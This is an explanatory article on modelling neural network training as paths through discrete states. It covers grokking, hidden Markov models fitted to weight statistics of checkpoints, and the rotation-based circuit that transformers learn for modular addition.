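# Training as a path through discrete states: what state graphs show about when neural networks learn

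## What does it mean to describe training as a path through states?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program measures the network's error on example data, changes every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Some researchers describe the process as a path through a small number of distinct states. They draw the states as the vertices of a graph and the observed changes between states as edges, then compare training runs by the route each took and the time it spent along the way.

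### Weights, losses and checkpoints

The error that training reduces goes by the name of loss. It is a single number, computed from the network's answers and the correct ones, and it is high when the answers are poor. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise it fastest, so each update moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give the rule in a form that simplifies to this:

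θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights at step t, L is the loss on a small batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. λ is weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero and which some training recipes leave out. The method is called stochastic gradient descent because each batch is usually a random sample of the data.

Researchers usually save copies of a network's weights during training, called checkpoints. Even a small research network may have several hundred thousand weights, so each checkpoint is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A training run is therefore already a path through that space, before any states are defined. A state graph replaces each point on the path with one of perhaps five or six labels. This discards nearly all the information about the weights, in the hope that the label keeps what matters.

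Researchers measure training loss on the examples used to update the network's weights, and validation loss on examples they hold back. A low training loss proves little on its own, because a network with enough weights can memorise the answers. The usual goal of training is generalisation, which means good performance on the held-back examples.

Finally, training depends on chance. A program draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the data, and a single number, the random seed, determines both. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds start from different weights and process the examples in a different order. Sometimes these differences have little effect, and sometimes one run learns a task long before the other.

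### Two loss curves that separate and meet again

The standard example of strange timing comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), by a group mostly at OpenAI. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to divide modulo 97. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round to 0. One divided by two is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. Leaving out division by zero, there are 9,312 such problems. The researchers trained the network on a random half and kept the rest for validation. They represented each number as a symbol that carried no information about its size, so the network could only work out the structure from the problems.

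The training and validation losses diverge from about step 100. The network gets nearly every training problem right before step 1,000, but the validation loss keeps rising until about step 100,000. Anyone who checked at step 50,000 would have seen a plain case of memorisation and probably stopped the run. The validation loss then falls, and validation accuracy becomes nearly perfect close to step 1,000,000, after about a thousand times as many steps as training accuracy took.

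Power and colleagues named this late generalisation grokking. They found it typical of all the operations they studied when the training set was close to the smallest that would work. With more data, the two curves tended to track each other. Grokking therefore depends on the training set-up, including the amount of data, and a different set-up for the same task may produce no gap between the curves.

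A rapid and lasting change of this kind is often called a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics and usually used loosely. The division run has two, first memorisation and later generalisation. How rapid they look depends a good deal on the scale used for training steps. On a logarithmic scale, the late rise in validation accuracy looks like a jump, but it begins around step 100,000 and ends near step one million, which makes it by far the longest part of the run. It is reasonable to call these changes transitions, but a sharp corner in a plot is weak evidence that anything happened suddenly inside the network.

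### What a Markov chain claims

The mathematics behind the state graphs is older than neural networks. A Markov chain is a model of something that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with a diagram of the weather: three circles for hot, cold and warm days, with arrows between them. Each arrow carries the probability of tomorrow's weather given today's, and the arrows leaving any circle add up to 1. The same diagram as a table:

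| Today | Hot tomorrow | Cold tomorrow | Warm tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cold | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Warm | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The probability of a whole path is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability on each arrow it follows. If the first day is hot with probability 0.1 and cold with probability 0.7, then four hot days in a row have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.02. The sequence cold, hot, cold, hot has probability 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0007. Weather in this model tends to persist because of the arrows that lead from a state back to itself.

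Describing training as a path through states makes the strong assumption that the odds of a run's next state depend only on its present state, not on how it got there. A weather forecast that made the same assumption would use today's weather and ignore last week's. In training, checkpoints take the place of days, and states such as "memorising", "generalising" and "converged" take the place of the weather.

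This is almost literally true of the weights, because the update rule above uses only θₜ and a fresh batch of data. Some optimisers also use running averages of past gradients, which then have to count as part of the present state. It is a much stronger claim about a handful of labels, since two checkpoints can share a label and have very different weights.

If a state has a fixed probability of ending at each step, it is as likely to end at its hundredth step, if it lasts that long, as at its first. A cold spell in the table lasts five days on average, and its chance of ending the next day is always 0.2. Long flat stretches of training do not seem to follow this pattern. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials of networks learning a sparse parity, a puzzle in which the answer depends on a few hidden positions in a string of bits. No run finished near the start, whereas a constant chance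 of success at every step would have made the earliest finishes the most common. A graph that represents the whole plateau as one state will therefore get the waiting times wrong, although several states in a row come closer. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the main work on training maps, lists the Markov assumption among its limitations.

Nobody can read a state directly off a checkpoint, so it has to be inferred. Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar problem, in which a climatologist has lost the weather records and has only a diary of how many ice creams someone ate each day. Eating three suggests that the day was hot, while eating only one suggests that it was cold. A hidden Markov model formalises this kind of inference. Its unseen state changes as a Markov chain, and each state produces the observed values with its own probabilities. When the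 model is applied to training, the observed values are statistics of the weights.

### Three ways to define a state

Researchers have defined a state of training in three ways, and the definitions do not have to match.

One statistical way to define the states, used by Hu and colleagues, is to measure each checkpoint, fit a model to the measurements, and use the fit to place the boundaries between states. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, from ICLR Blogposts, gives a small demonstration in which a hidden Markov model divided a modular addition run into three states that roughly match memorisation, generalisation and convergence. The model was given only weight statistics, with no loss values. This counts in the method's favour, because it means the change in behaviour was detectable in quantities as crude as norms and averages. However, this type of fit returns states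 whatever the data look like, and the result depends on which measurements are used.

Researchers can also define states by the mechanism the network uses to do the task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm by which a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network turns numbers into rotations round a circle and combines the rotations. This let them measure how far the network relied on the algorithm at any moment. They divided the run into memorisation (up to about epoch 1,400, an epoch being one pass through the training data), circuit formation (to about 9,400) and cleanup (to about 14,000). Training and test loss both stay flat throughout circuit formation, although the general method is taking shape during those 8,000 or so epochs. The sudden improvement on unseen problems comes only in cleanup,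 as weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution. These states have a clear meaning, but identifying them takes a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on one particular task.

These three stages do not match the three states in the blog post, which go from memorisation to generalisation and include no counterpart to "circuit formation". The training data also differed. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the possible problems, while the run in the blog post used 80%.

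The remaining way to define states starts from theory, treating the loss as the height of a landscape over all possible weights. A saddle is a point where the ground is level but falls away in some direction, and a training run that comes near one slows down before moving away. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, derive stages of learning from this picture, with plateaus near saddles and quick drops in loss between them. A state is then a region of the landscape, and nobody has to fit or interpret it. But Zhang et al. also note that the same architecture can train smoothly, with no stages, if the initial weights are different.

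One definition is based on measurements, one on the algorithm inside the network, and one on the shape of the loss. If all three gave the same boundaries between states in the same training run, that would be good evidence that the states are more than a convenience. Where they disagree, "state" means different things. How far they agree has to be tested by experiment for each task.

### Where the programme came from

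Two months after the grokking paper, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described a similarly abrupt change in language models. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that every model with more than one layer went through a short early period, visible as a bump in the training loss. During that period the models form induction heads, components that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and copy what came after it. The models also acquire most of their ability to use earlier text in predicting later text. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence linking induction heads to this ability in small attention-only models, and mainly correlational evidence in large models.

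The natural next step was to look for gradual progress that the loss doesn't show. Barak and colleagues argued that a network learning a sparse parity task makes steady progress of this kind during the long stretch when its loss is flat. A quantity that tracks this progress is called a progress measure. Nanda and colleagues then built progress measures for modular addition, based on the mechanism they had uncovered.

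Hu and colleagues wanted to do this without the work by hand. Their first version, *Latent State Transitions in Training Dynamics*, was a 2023 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, and its abstract opens with grokking and induction heads as known examples of distinct phases. The longer version, *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, appeared the same year in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research. They chose a model with discrete states because the work on induction heads and on modular addition had shown a few qualitatively distinct stages. This slightly overstates the support from Nanda and colleagues, who concluded that grokking arises from gradual amplification rather than a sudden shift. The discreteness is better taken as a modelling choice than as a finding from earlier work.

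One of the four, Naomi Saphra, has argued more broadly for studying training. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra objects to methods that examine only the finished network, because without its history "it is difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". Saphra draws a comparison with evolutionary biology, and repeated it to Quanta Magazine (2025).

The journal version begins with a more practical puzzle, the effect of randomness. Hu and colleagues point out that practitioners have decent intuitions about what a higher learning rate will do to a run, but hardly any about what a different seed will do. Yet in their modular addition experiment, with 40 seeds, some runs converged thousands of epochs before others. Barak and colleagues had already found part of the answer for sparse parity. When they repeated training from one set of initial weights with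 different batches, the runs finished at similar times, so the starting point mattered much more than the order of the data. But this didn't show what the slow runs were doing before they converged. To find out, Hu and colleagues wanted to label every checkpoint of every run and see whether the slow runs took a different route or only took longer over the same one.

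## How is a map of training built from saved checkpoints?

Hu and colleagues train the same network many times, with 40 seeds in most experiments, and save checkpoints during each run. They reduce every checkpoint to 14 numbers, rescale them within each run, and fit a single hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences. The model assigns each checkpoint to a latent state, and the moves that runs made between states become the edges of the map.

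### Fourteen numbers for each checkpoint

In principle the model could take the weights themselves as its observations, but it would need too many parameters. A multidimensional Gaussian needs a mean for every dimension and a covariance for every pair of dimensions. A network with 200,000 weights would need about 20 billion variances and covariances for each latent state, which can't be estimated from 40 runs. Using 14 statistics instead reduces that number to 105.

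Nine of the statistics describe how the weights are spread out, and five describe what each layer does to its input.

| Group | Statistic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the weights | L1 norm | Sum of the absolute weights, averaged over the weight matrices |
| | L2 norm | Square root of the sum of squared weights, averaged over the matrices |
| | L1/L2 | Ratio of the two norms, averaged over the matrices |
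| | Mean, median and variance of the weights | Three statistics, each taken over all the weights together |
| | Mean, median and variance of the biases | The same three for the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its result |
| Function of each layer | Trace | Sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, averaged over the matrices |
| | Spectral norm | Largest singular value of a matrix, averaged over the matrices |
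| | Trace/spectral norm | Ratio of the two, averaged over the matrices |
| | Mean and variance of the singular values | Two statistics, taken over all the matrices |

The L1/L2 ratio measures sparsity, meaning how far a few large weights dominate the rest. It is 1 for a matrix with a single non-zero weight and 100 for a matrix with 10,000 equal weights. The singular values measure how much a layer stretches its input in different directions when it multiplies the input by its weight matrix.

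These measurements are crude. Randomly shuffling the weights within each matrix of a trained network would almost certainly stop it working, but wouldn't change any of the nine statistics in the first group. The damage could show up only in the second group. Hu and colleagues leave out the embedding matrices, which turn input symbols into lists of numbers, and the layer-normalisation weights, because they mainly want to follow changes in the function the network computes.

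The hidden units of a network have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same function with their units listed differently. Crude summaries such as norms, averages and singular values have the practical advantage of being the same for both (the trace is an exception). In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained small classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, with ten seeds for each period. Guan worked with the weights directly, and so first had to match up the hidden units across seeds. Guan then compressed the weights to a few coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. This avoids choosing statistics by hand, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation of their own method, but the coordinates are harder to interpret than a norm.

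### Rescaling within each run

The statistics differ enormously in size. In the language models that Hu and colleagues studied, for example, the average weight settles at around 0.000037, whereas a norm adds up contributions from a whole matrix. Hidden Markov models are sensitive to such differences, so Hu and colleagues standardise each statistic separately in each run:

z̃ₜ = (zₜ − m) / s

Here zₜ is the statistic at checkpoint t, and m and s are its mean and standard deviation over the run's first 1,000 checkpoints, or over all of them if there are fewer. A value of +1 means the statistic is one standard deviation above that mean.

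Standardising a statistic within each run removes its level and the size of its changes. If the L2 norm falls from 60 to 40 in one run and from 30 to 29 in another, and the two curves have the same shape, the standardised values are identical. The training map therefore cannot show that the first run had the larger norm throughout, or that its norm changed by twenty times as much.

Standardisation also makes a statistic of a run's weights depend on how long it stays at each level. Suppose a statistic starts at 1 and later drops to 0. If the drop comes after a fifth of the checkpoints, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the two levels become +2 and −0.5. If the drop comes after four fifths of the checkpoints, they become +0.5 and −2. A hidden Markov model fitted to both runs might need separate states for them, even though the raw values were the same. This could explain some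 of the differences between the paths of fast and slow runs, and refitting the maps with a common scale would be a useful check.

This also means that researchers cannot place a run on the map early in training. At checkpoint 100, m and s depend on checkpoints that do not exist yet. Researchers could use the average so far, but it would keep changing, and the states of old checkpoints could change with it. The blog post from ICLR Blogposts suggests using fitted states to analyse new training runs. This is reasonable for a finished run, or for a long one after its first 1,000 checkpoints, but it does not give an early warning.

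Guan instead used a common scale, with one mean and standard deviation per coordinate across all periods and seeds. This preserves differences in level between the trained networks. For ordinary training runs, a scale fixed from earlier runs would also let someone label a new run while it is still training. However, a run with unusually large weights might end up in its own state for that reason alone.

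### What the model contains

A hidden Markov model with K latent states has three sets of parameters. The initial probabilities say how likely a run is to start in each state. The transition matrix holds the probability of moving from any state i to any state j between one checkpoint and the next:

aᵢⱼ = P(sₜ = j | sₜ₋₁ = i)

Each row of this matrix adds up to 1, as the rows of the weather table did. Finally, the emission distribution gives the probability of the observed values in each state. In the ice-cream example it was a short list of probabilities for one, two or three ice creams. The 14 statistics are continuous, so Hu and colleagues use a Gaussian:

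p(zₜ | sₜ = k) = N(zₜ; μₖ, Cₖ)

From here on, zₜ stands for the whole list of standardised statistics at checkpoint t. The mean μₖ is the typical list for state k, and the covariance matrix Cₖ describes how widely the statistics spread around it and how they vary together.

Besides the Markov assumption, the model assumes what Jurafsky and Martin call output independence, which means that an observation depends only on the current state and not on the previous observation. Real checkpoints violate this assumption because neighbouring ones have similar weights, so the norm at one closely predicts the norm at the next. The model can only represent a steadily climbing norm as a series of steps, which is one reason to question whether every fitted state is a real regime.

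To use the model, one has to work out how probable a sequence of observations is when the states are unknown. The direct way is to add up the probabilities of all possible state paths. With 6 states and 1,000 checkpoints there are 6¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, a number with 779 digits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, explain the standard shortcut, the forward algorithm. It keeps one running total per state:

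αₜ(j) = [Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) aᵢⱼ] · p(zₜ | sₜ = j)

αₜ(j) is the joint probability (or density, for continuous data) of the observations up to checkpoint t and of being in state j at t. Each value is calculated from the values at the previous checkpoint, the transition probabilities and the new observation, so 1,000 checkpoints take about 36,000 small steps. The values at the last checkpoint add up to the likelihood of the whole sequence. Dividing αₜ(j) by the sum of the values for all states at t gives the probability that the run is in state j at that checkpoint, given the observations so far.

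### Four observations worked by hand

Suppose we track a single statistic, perhaps a standardised L2 norm, and there are two states. The statistic has a mean of +1 in the "high" state and −1 in the "low" state, with a variance of 0.25 in both. A run is equally likely to start in either state, then stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The four observed values are +1.0, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.9.

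With these numbers, the Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−2(z − μ)²). The first observation, +1.0, has a relative density of 1 in the high state and 0.0003 in the low state, which raises the probability of the high state from 0.5 to 0.9997. Before the second observation, the 0.1 chance of switching reduces this probability to 0.900. The second observation, +0.3, has a relative density of 0.375 in the high state and 0.034 in the low state. Multiplying each state's probability by its density gives 0.900 × 0.375 = 0.338 for high and 0.100 × 0.034 = 0.003 for low, so the probability of the high state is now about 0.99. The remaining steps follow the same pattern.

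| Checkpoint | Observed value | P(high) before observing it | P(high) after observing it | P(high) given all four values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | 0.500 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.930 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.892 | 0.625 | 0.157 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.600 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The value at the third checkpoint, −0.2, is closer to the low mean than to the high one, but the high state is still more probable because runs seldom switch. By the fourth checkpoint the run has clearly reached the low state, so it probably switched at checkpoint 3. Taking the fourth value into account lowers the probability of the high state at checkpoint 3 to 0.157. Computing the last column requires a second pass through the data, from the end to the beginning.

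To turn probabilities into labels, Guan uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable path through the states. Here that path is high, high, low, low. If the fourth value had been +0.9 instead, the path would have stayed high throughout, with the brief dip to −0.2 treated as noise. This is because switching to low and back is 81 times less probable than staying high, while the value −0.2 is only about five times more probable in the low state.

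### Fitting the model

The example took the means, variance and transition probabilities as given. In practice they have to come from the data, and the usual method is the Baum-Welch algorithm. It begins with a guess at the parameters and uses it to calculate the probability of each state at every checkpoint, with both passes through the data. It then re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities. The new mean of a state is a weighted average of the observations:

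μₖ = Σₜ γₜ(k) zₜ / Σₜ γₜ(k)

The weight γₜ(k) is the probability of state k at checkpoint t given the whole sequence, as in the last column of the table. One round on the four observations would move the means from +1 and −1 to about +0.60 and −0.55. The algorithm updates the covariances similarly and sets each transition probability to the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of departures from i, counting a stay as a departure to the same state. It repeats the cycle until the parameters settle.

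No round of the algorithm can lower the likelihood, but it may settle on a solution that is only a local optimum. Guan therefore started it from several random guesses and kept the solution with the highest likelihood. Otherwise, two fits to the same training runs could produce maps with different states.

Someone also has to decide how many states there should be. Adding a state nearly always improves the fit to the training sequences, so the likelihood alone would favour very large maps. Hu and colleagues fit the model on 80% of the runs and use the other 20%, or 8 runs out of 40, to choose the number of states with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

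BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood from the forward algorithm, n is the number of observations and m is the number of parameters. The first term penalizes complexity. With a full covariance matrix for 14 statistics, each state has 14 means and 105 variances and covariances. Adding the transition and initial probabilities gives 619 parameters for five states and 749 for six. If there were 10,000 checkpoints, a sixth state would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 599, or 0.06 per checkpoint, to be worth adding.

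A common alternative, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), has a penalty of 2m and would require an increase of only 130. Hu and colleagues preferred the BIC because it leads to simpler models, which are easier to interpret. Statisticians usually calculate either criterion on the data used for fitting, where the penalty takes the place of a held-out test. Calculating the BIC on held-out runs uses both the penalty and a held-out test to guard against an overly complex map.

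Guan chose the number of states mainly by the BIC, then compared this criterion with the log-likelihood of a held-out seed after fitting the model on the other nine. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, applied the method of Hu and colleagues to small language models and tried every number of states from 1 to 20. Both the BIC and the AIC were lowest at five. This agreement supports the five-state model over the other hidden Markov models, but it cannot show that five real regimes exist.

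### Does the full model improve on simpler ones?

Hu and colleagues compared their model with two simpler alternatives. One was k-means clustering, which assigns each checkpoint to the group with the nearest centre, without regard to the order of the checkpoints. The other was a hidden Markov model of the L2 norm alone, which they chose because the L2 norm was among the most important statistics in every setting. In each case they used the BIC to choose the number of groups or states.

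| Training runs | k-means | HMM on L2 norm | HMM on all 14 statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Sparse parity | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16 | 11 | 6 |

The stabilised and destabilised rows come from runs in which Hu and colleagues changed the network or the training recipe. The full model needs the fewest states in every row. For modular addition it needs 6, compared with 15 for the L2 norm alone and 16 for k-means. Hu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because having more states makes each one less meaningful.

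The comparison is less decisive than it looks because 16 seems to have been the limit for k-means. Hu and colleagues note that it tended to use the maximum number of clusters they allowed. With a higher limit, the BIC might have selected 20 or 50. The 16s in the table show only that no smaller number of clusters gave a better BIC. K-means may have used so many clusters partly because it cannot treat a short excursion as noise, as the hidden Markov model did with the dip to −0.2.

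The gap between 15 and 6 partly reflects how the BIC counts parameters. With a single statistic, each state needs only one mean and one variance, so going from 15 to 16 states adds 33 parameters. With 14 statistics and full covariances, going from 6 to 7 states adds 132, so the penalty for another state is about four times as large. Extra statistics also give a new state more opportunities to improve the likelihood, so the penalty alone doesn't determine the number of states. Still, a low number of states is only weak evidence that the full model has found better boundaries. Hu and colleagues warn that BIC values are not comparable across the three types of model, so the table doesn't directly show which type fits best.

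The baselines do show that the number of states depends heavily on the choice of measurements. A map of the modular addition runs based only on the L2 norm would have 15 vertices. It would be harder to read, but the comparison doesn't prove it wrong.

### From the fitted model to the map

A model with six states allows 30 different moves from one state to another. Baum-Welch can give many of them a small probability even if they never appear in the most likely state sequence for any run. Hu and colleagues remove an edge only if it appears in none of these sequences, so an edge that a single run used stays on the map. Keeping rare routes makes sense in a study of unusual seeds, but the map needs to show how many runs used each edge.

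This pruning still allows forks and returns to earlier states. Guan's model is stricter. From state i it can only stay in i or move to state i + 1, because Guan was studying a stream of data in which old conditions were not expected to return. Such a model would produce a linear map whatever the runs did. Hu and colleagues' model could have represented forks or returns, so when it produces a linear map, that is a finding about the runs.

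The states are numbered arbitrarily, so state 3 may come first in one fitted model and last in another, and it need not correspond to state 3 in a model fitted to different runs. Elgaar and Amiri wanted to compare language models trained on the same text in different orders, so they fitted one hidden Markov model to all the orders together. This gave every order the same set of states, so the time spent in each state could be compared. Researchers also need the same states across runs when they relate time in a state to convergence time, as Hu and colleagues do with a regression.

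Hu and colleagues describe an edge from state j to state k by subtracting the states' means, μₖ − μⱼ. In the worked example, the edge from high to low would have the label "L2 norm falls by 2 standard deviations". The 14 statistics give 14 differences, so they report only the three that matter most for recognising the new state.

They rank the statistics by how strongly a small change in each would affect the probability of the state. Formally, the score of statistic i for state k is the size of the gradient of the log posterior, the posterior being the probability of the state given the observations so far:

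| ∂ log p(sₜ = k | z₁, …, zₜ) / ∂zₜ[i] |

For Gaussian emissions the whole vector of derivatives has a closed form. Writing pₜ(j) for the posterior probability of state j at checkpoint t, it is:

Cₖ⁻¹(μₖ − zₜ) − Σⱼ pₜ(j) Cⱼ⁻¹(μⱼ − zₜ)

The first term is the pull of the observation towards the mean of state k. The second is the average pull towards all the states' means, weighted by each state's probability. If state k is already almost certain, the two terms nearly cancel.

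In the two-state example, the formula reduces to 8 times the probability of the other state, where 8 is the distance between the means (2) divided by the variance (0.25). The gradient therefore has size 4 at even odds and 0.08 at 99% certainty. Far from a boundary between states, no small change in any statistic would alter the label, so the ranking compares numbers close to zero. The ranking is most informative near a boundary, which is where Hu and colleagues apply it. It shows which statistics distinguish the new state from the other states at the moment of crossing, but not what caused the crossing.

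To combine runs, the method averages the sizes of the gradients, which gives more weight to runs with an ambiguous crossing. In the example, the most probable path enters the low state at checkpoint 3, where the gradient for that state is 8 × 0.625 = 5. If the statistic had dropped straight from +1.0 to −0.9, the gradient would have been about 0.05, so one run with an ambiguous crossing could count as much as nearly a hundred runs with a clear one.

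An earlier version by Hu and colleagues used an erroneous formula instead of the gradient. It ranked the statistics by the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix, Cₖ⁻¹[i,i]. If the statistics vary independently, each entry is 1 divided by that statistic's variance, so the statistic that varied least in a state ranked as the most important. The derivation treated the probabilities of the observation under the other states as constant, although they also change with the observation, and it dropped the term containing the distance from the state's mean.

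In the worked example, the old score would be 4 at every checkpoint, no matter how certain the state is. The error is more serious for a second statistic that has mean 0 and variance 0.01 in both states and is independent of the first. The old formula would give this statistic a score of 100 and rank it first, but its correct gradient is zero because it carries no information about which state the run is in.

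Nguyen Hung Quang alerted Hu and colleagues to the mistake, and Quang and Khoa Doan suggested the replacement. The journal version is not fully consistent with the correction, because its discussion of modular addition still describes using the covariance matrices to choose the top three statistics. The error affected only which statistics appear on an edge and in what order, not the assignment of checkpoints to states, the edges themselves or the differences between the means.

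## What does the map show when a network learns modular addition?

Modular addition is a good test of training maps because researchers know in detail how a network performs it. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm and tracked its development during training. Hu and colleagues then fitted a map to 40 runs on the same task, using only general statistics of the weights. If the states on the map are real stages of learning, some of their boundaries should match stages in the algorithm's development.

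The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum modulo 113. For 60 and 80, the answer is 140 − 113 = 27. There are 12,769 ordered pairs, and Hu and colleagues trained on 3,831 of them, or 30%. Their network was a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard size. Their weight decay of 1.0, at a learning rate of 0.001, shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each update, so a weight would halve in about 700 updates if the gradient didn't change it.

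Hu and colleagues copied the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, apart from a small difference in batch size. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set for every update, while Hu and colleagues used batches of 2,048 pairs, which makes two updates per epoch.

### Three routes through six states

Every run starts in state 1 and reaches a low loss in state 3. Hu and colleagues identify three routes between the two states. The last column of the table shows how the L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, changes as a run leaves state 1.

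| Route | Convergence | Change in L2 norm on leaving state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | Fastest of the three | Falls by 1.68 standard deviations |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | In between | Falls by 0.59 |
| 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | Slowest of the three | Falls by 2.08 |

The network memorises its training pairs in state 1, where the training loss drops to near zero while the validation loss rises. The routes therefore separate only after memorisation. Runs with different seeds differ mainly in how the network gets from memorising to adding, and only a few do this quickly.

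Hu and colleagues call the fast runs' fall of 1.68 from state 1 to state 3 "just-right", because the slower runs begin with a smaller or larger fall. However, the edge labels are differences between the states' means, so on the map every route from state 1 to state 3 has the same net fall of 1.68. The fast runs make it in a single move. Runs that pass through state 2 fall by 0.59 and then by 1.09. Runs that visit state 5 before state 2 fall by 2.08, climb by 1.49, and then fall by 1.09.

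The labels also give only the size of a change, not its speed, although Hu and colleagues conclude that the timing of generalisation depends on how fast the norm drops. Because the statistics are rescaled within each run, the size of a fall in standard deviations depends partly on when it happens, so timing alone could account for some of the difference between 1.68 and 2.08. The map shows that slow runs pass through combinations of weight statistics that the fastest runs skip, but a regression on convergence time can't show whether those states cause the delay.

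### A different recipe gives a linear map

Hu and colleagues then added layer normalisation to the same transformer and trained it with a batch size of 256, down from 2,048. The network converged about 30 times faster, and the map became linear, with three states instead of six. Memorisation occurred in state 0 and generalisation in state 2.

The runs also became much more alike. Hu and colleagues measure the distance between two runs by comparing how they divide their checkpoints among the states. Averaged over all pairs of runs, this distance fell from 0.496 to 0.038. The task and the number of seeds were unchanged, so the forks in the first map come from the training recipe rather than from modular addition itself.

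Part of the speed-up may come from counting epochs instead of updates. With 3,831 training pairs, a batch size of 2,048 gives two updates per epoch, while a batch size of 256 gives 15. Hu and colleagues report convergence on the original map in epochs. If the factor of 30 also refers to epochs, the new recipe is only about four times faster per update.

The descriptions of the new recipe are also inconsistent. The caption for the linear map attributes the result to layer normalisation and "a lower learning rate". The main text and the appendix both give a smaller batch size instead, and the appendix lists a single learning rate, 0.001, for this task. The caption is probably a mistake. Hu and colleagues made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. They chose them because earlier work had linked both to a smoother loss landscape, and they conjecture that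 grokking results from a sharp one. The linear map is consistent with this, but they didn't measure sharpness in either set of runs.

### Addition by rotation

The network learns to treat the numbers from 0 to 112 as points spaced evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn brings the total back to the start, as modular arithmetic requires.

The network uses several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each step of 1 turns by an angle wₖ = 2πk/113, so the numbers go round k times before they return to 0. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its embedding matrix turns the input a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), and does the same for b. The later layers combine these values with the school formula for the cosine of a sum:

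cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

There is a matching formula for the sine. Finally the network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The αₖ are positive weights. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the maximum from every frequency. Wrong answers may get high values from some frequencies but not from every one. The table shows this for 60 + 80, with all the weights set to 1.

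| Frequency | Answer 27 (correct) | Answer 28 | Answer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

With frequency 14 alone, the network could hardly distinguish 27 from 35, but the other frequencies separate them easily. Although 28 is closer to 27, it scores lower than 35 because closeness on the number line means little once the numbers have wrapped around the circle dozens of times.

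The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increases the loss, while keeping only those five reduces it by 70%. For 433 of the 512 hidden-layer neurons, a simple expression in a single frequency also explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity.

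### Measuring the circuit while it forms

Because Nanda and colleagues knew which algorithm the trained network uses, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They call the parts of the network that carry out the algorithm a circuit, and they track the circuit's growth with two progress measures.

The restricted loss is the network's loss computed from only a constant and the parts of its output that depend on a + b at the five key frequencies. When this loss falls, the circuit is getting better at the task on its own.

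The excluded loss is computed the opposite way, by removing the key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be scattered over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones should do little harm while the network still relies on memorisation. A rising excluded loss means the network has come to depend on the circuit, even for pairs it had already memorised.

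| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and more steeply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives both phases. The embedding and output weights become much more concentrated on a few frequencies during cleanup.

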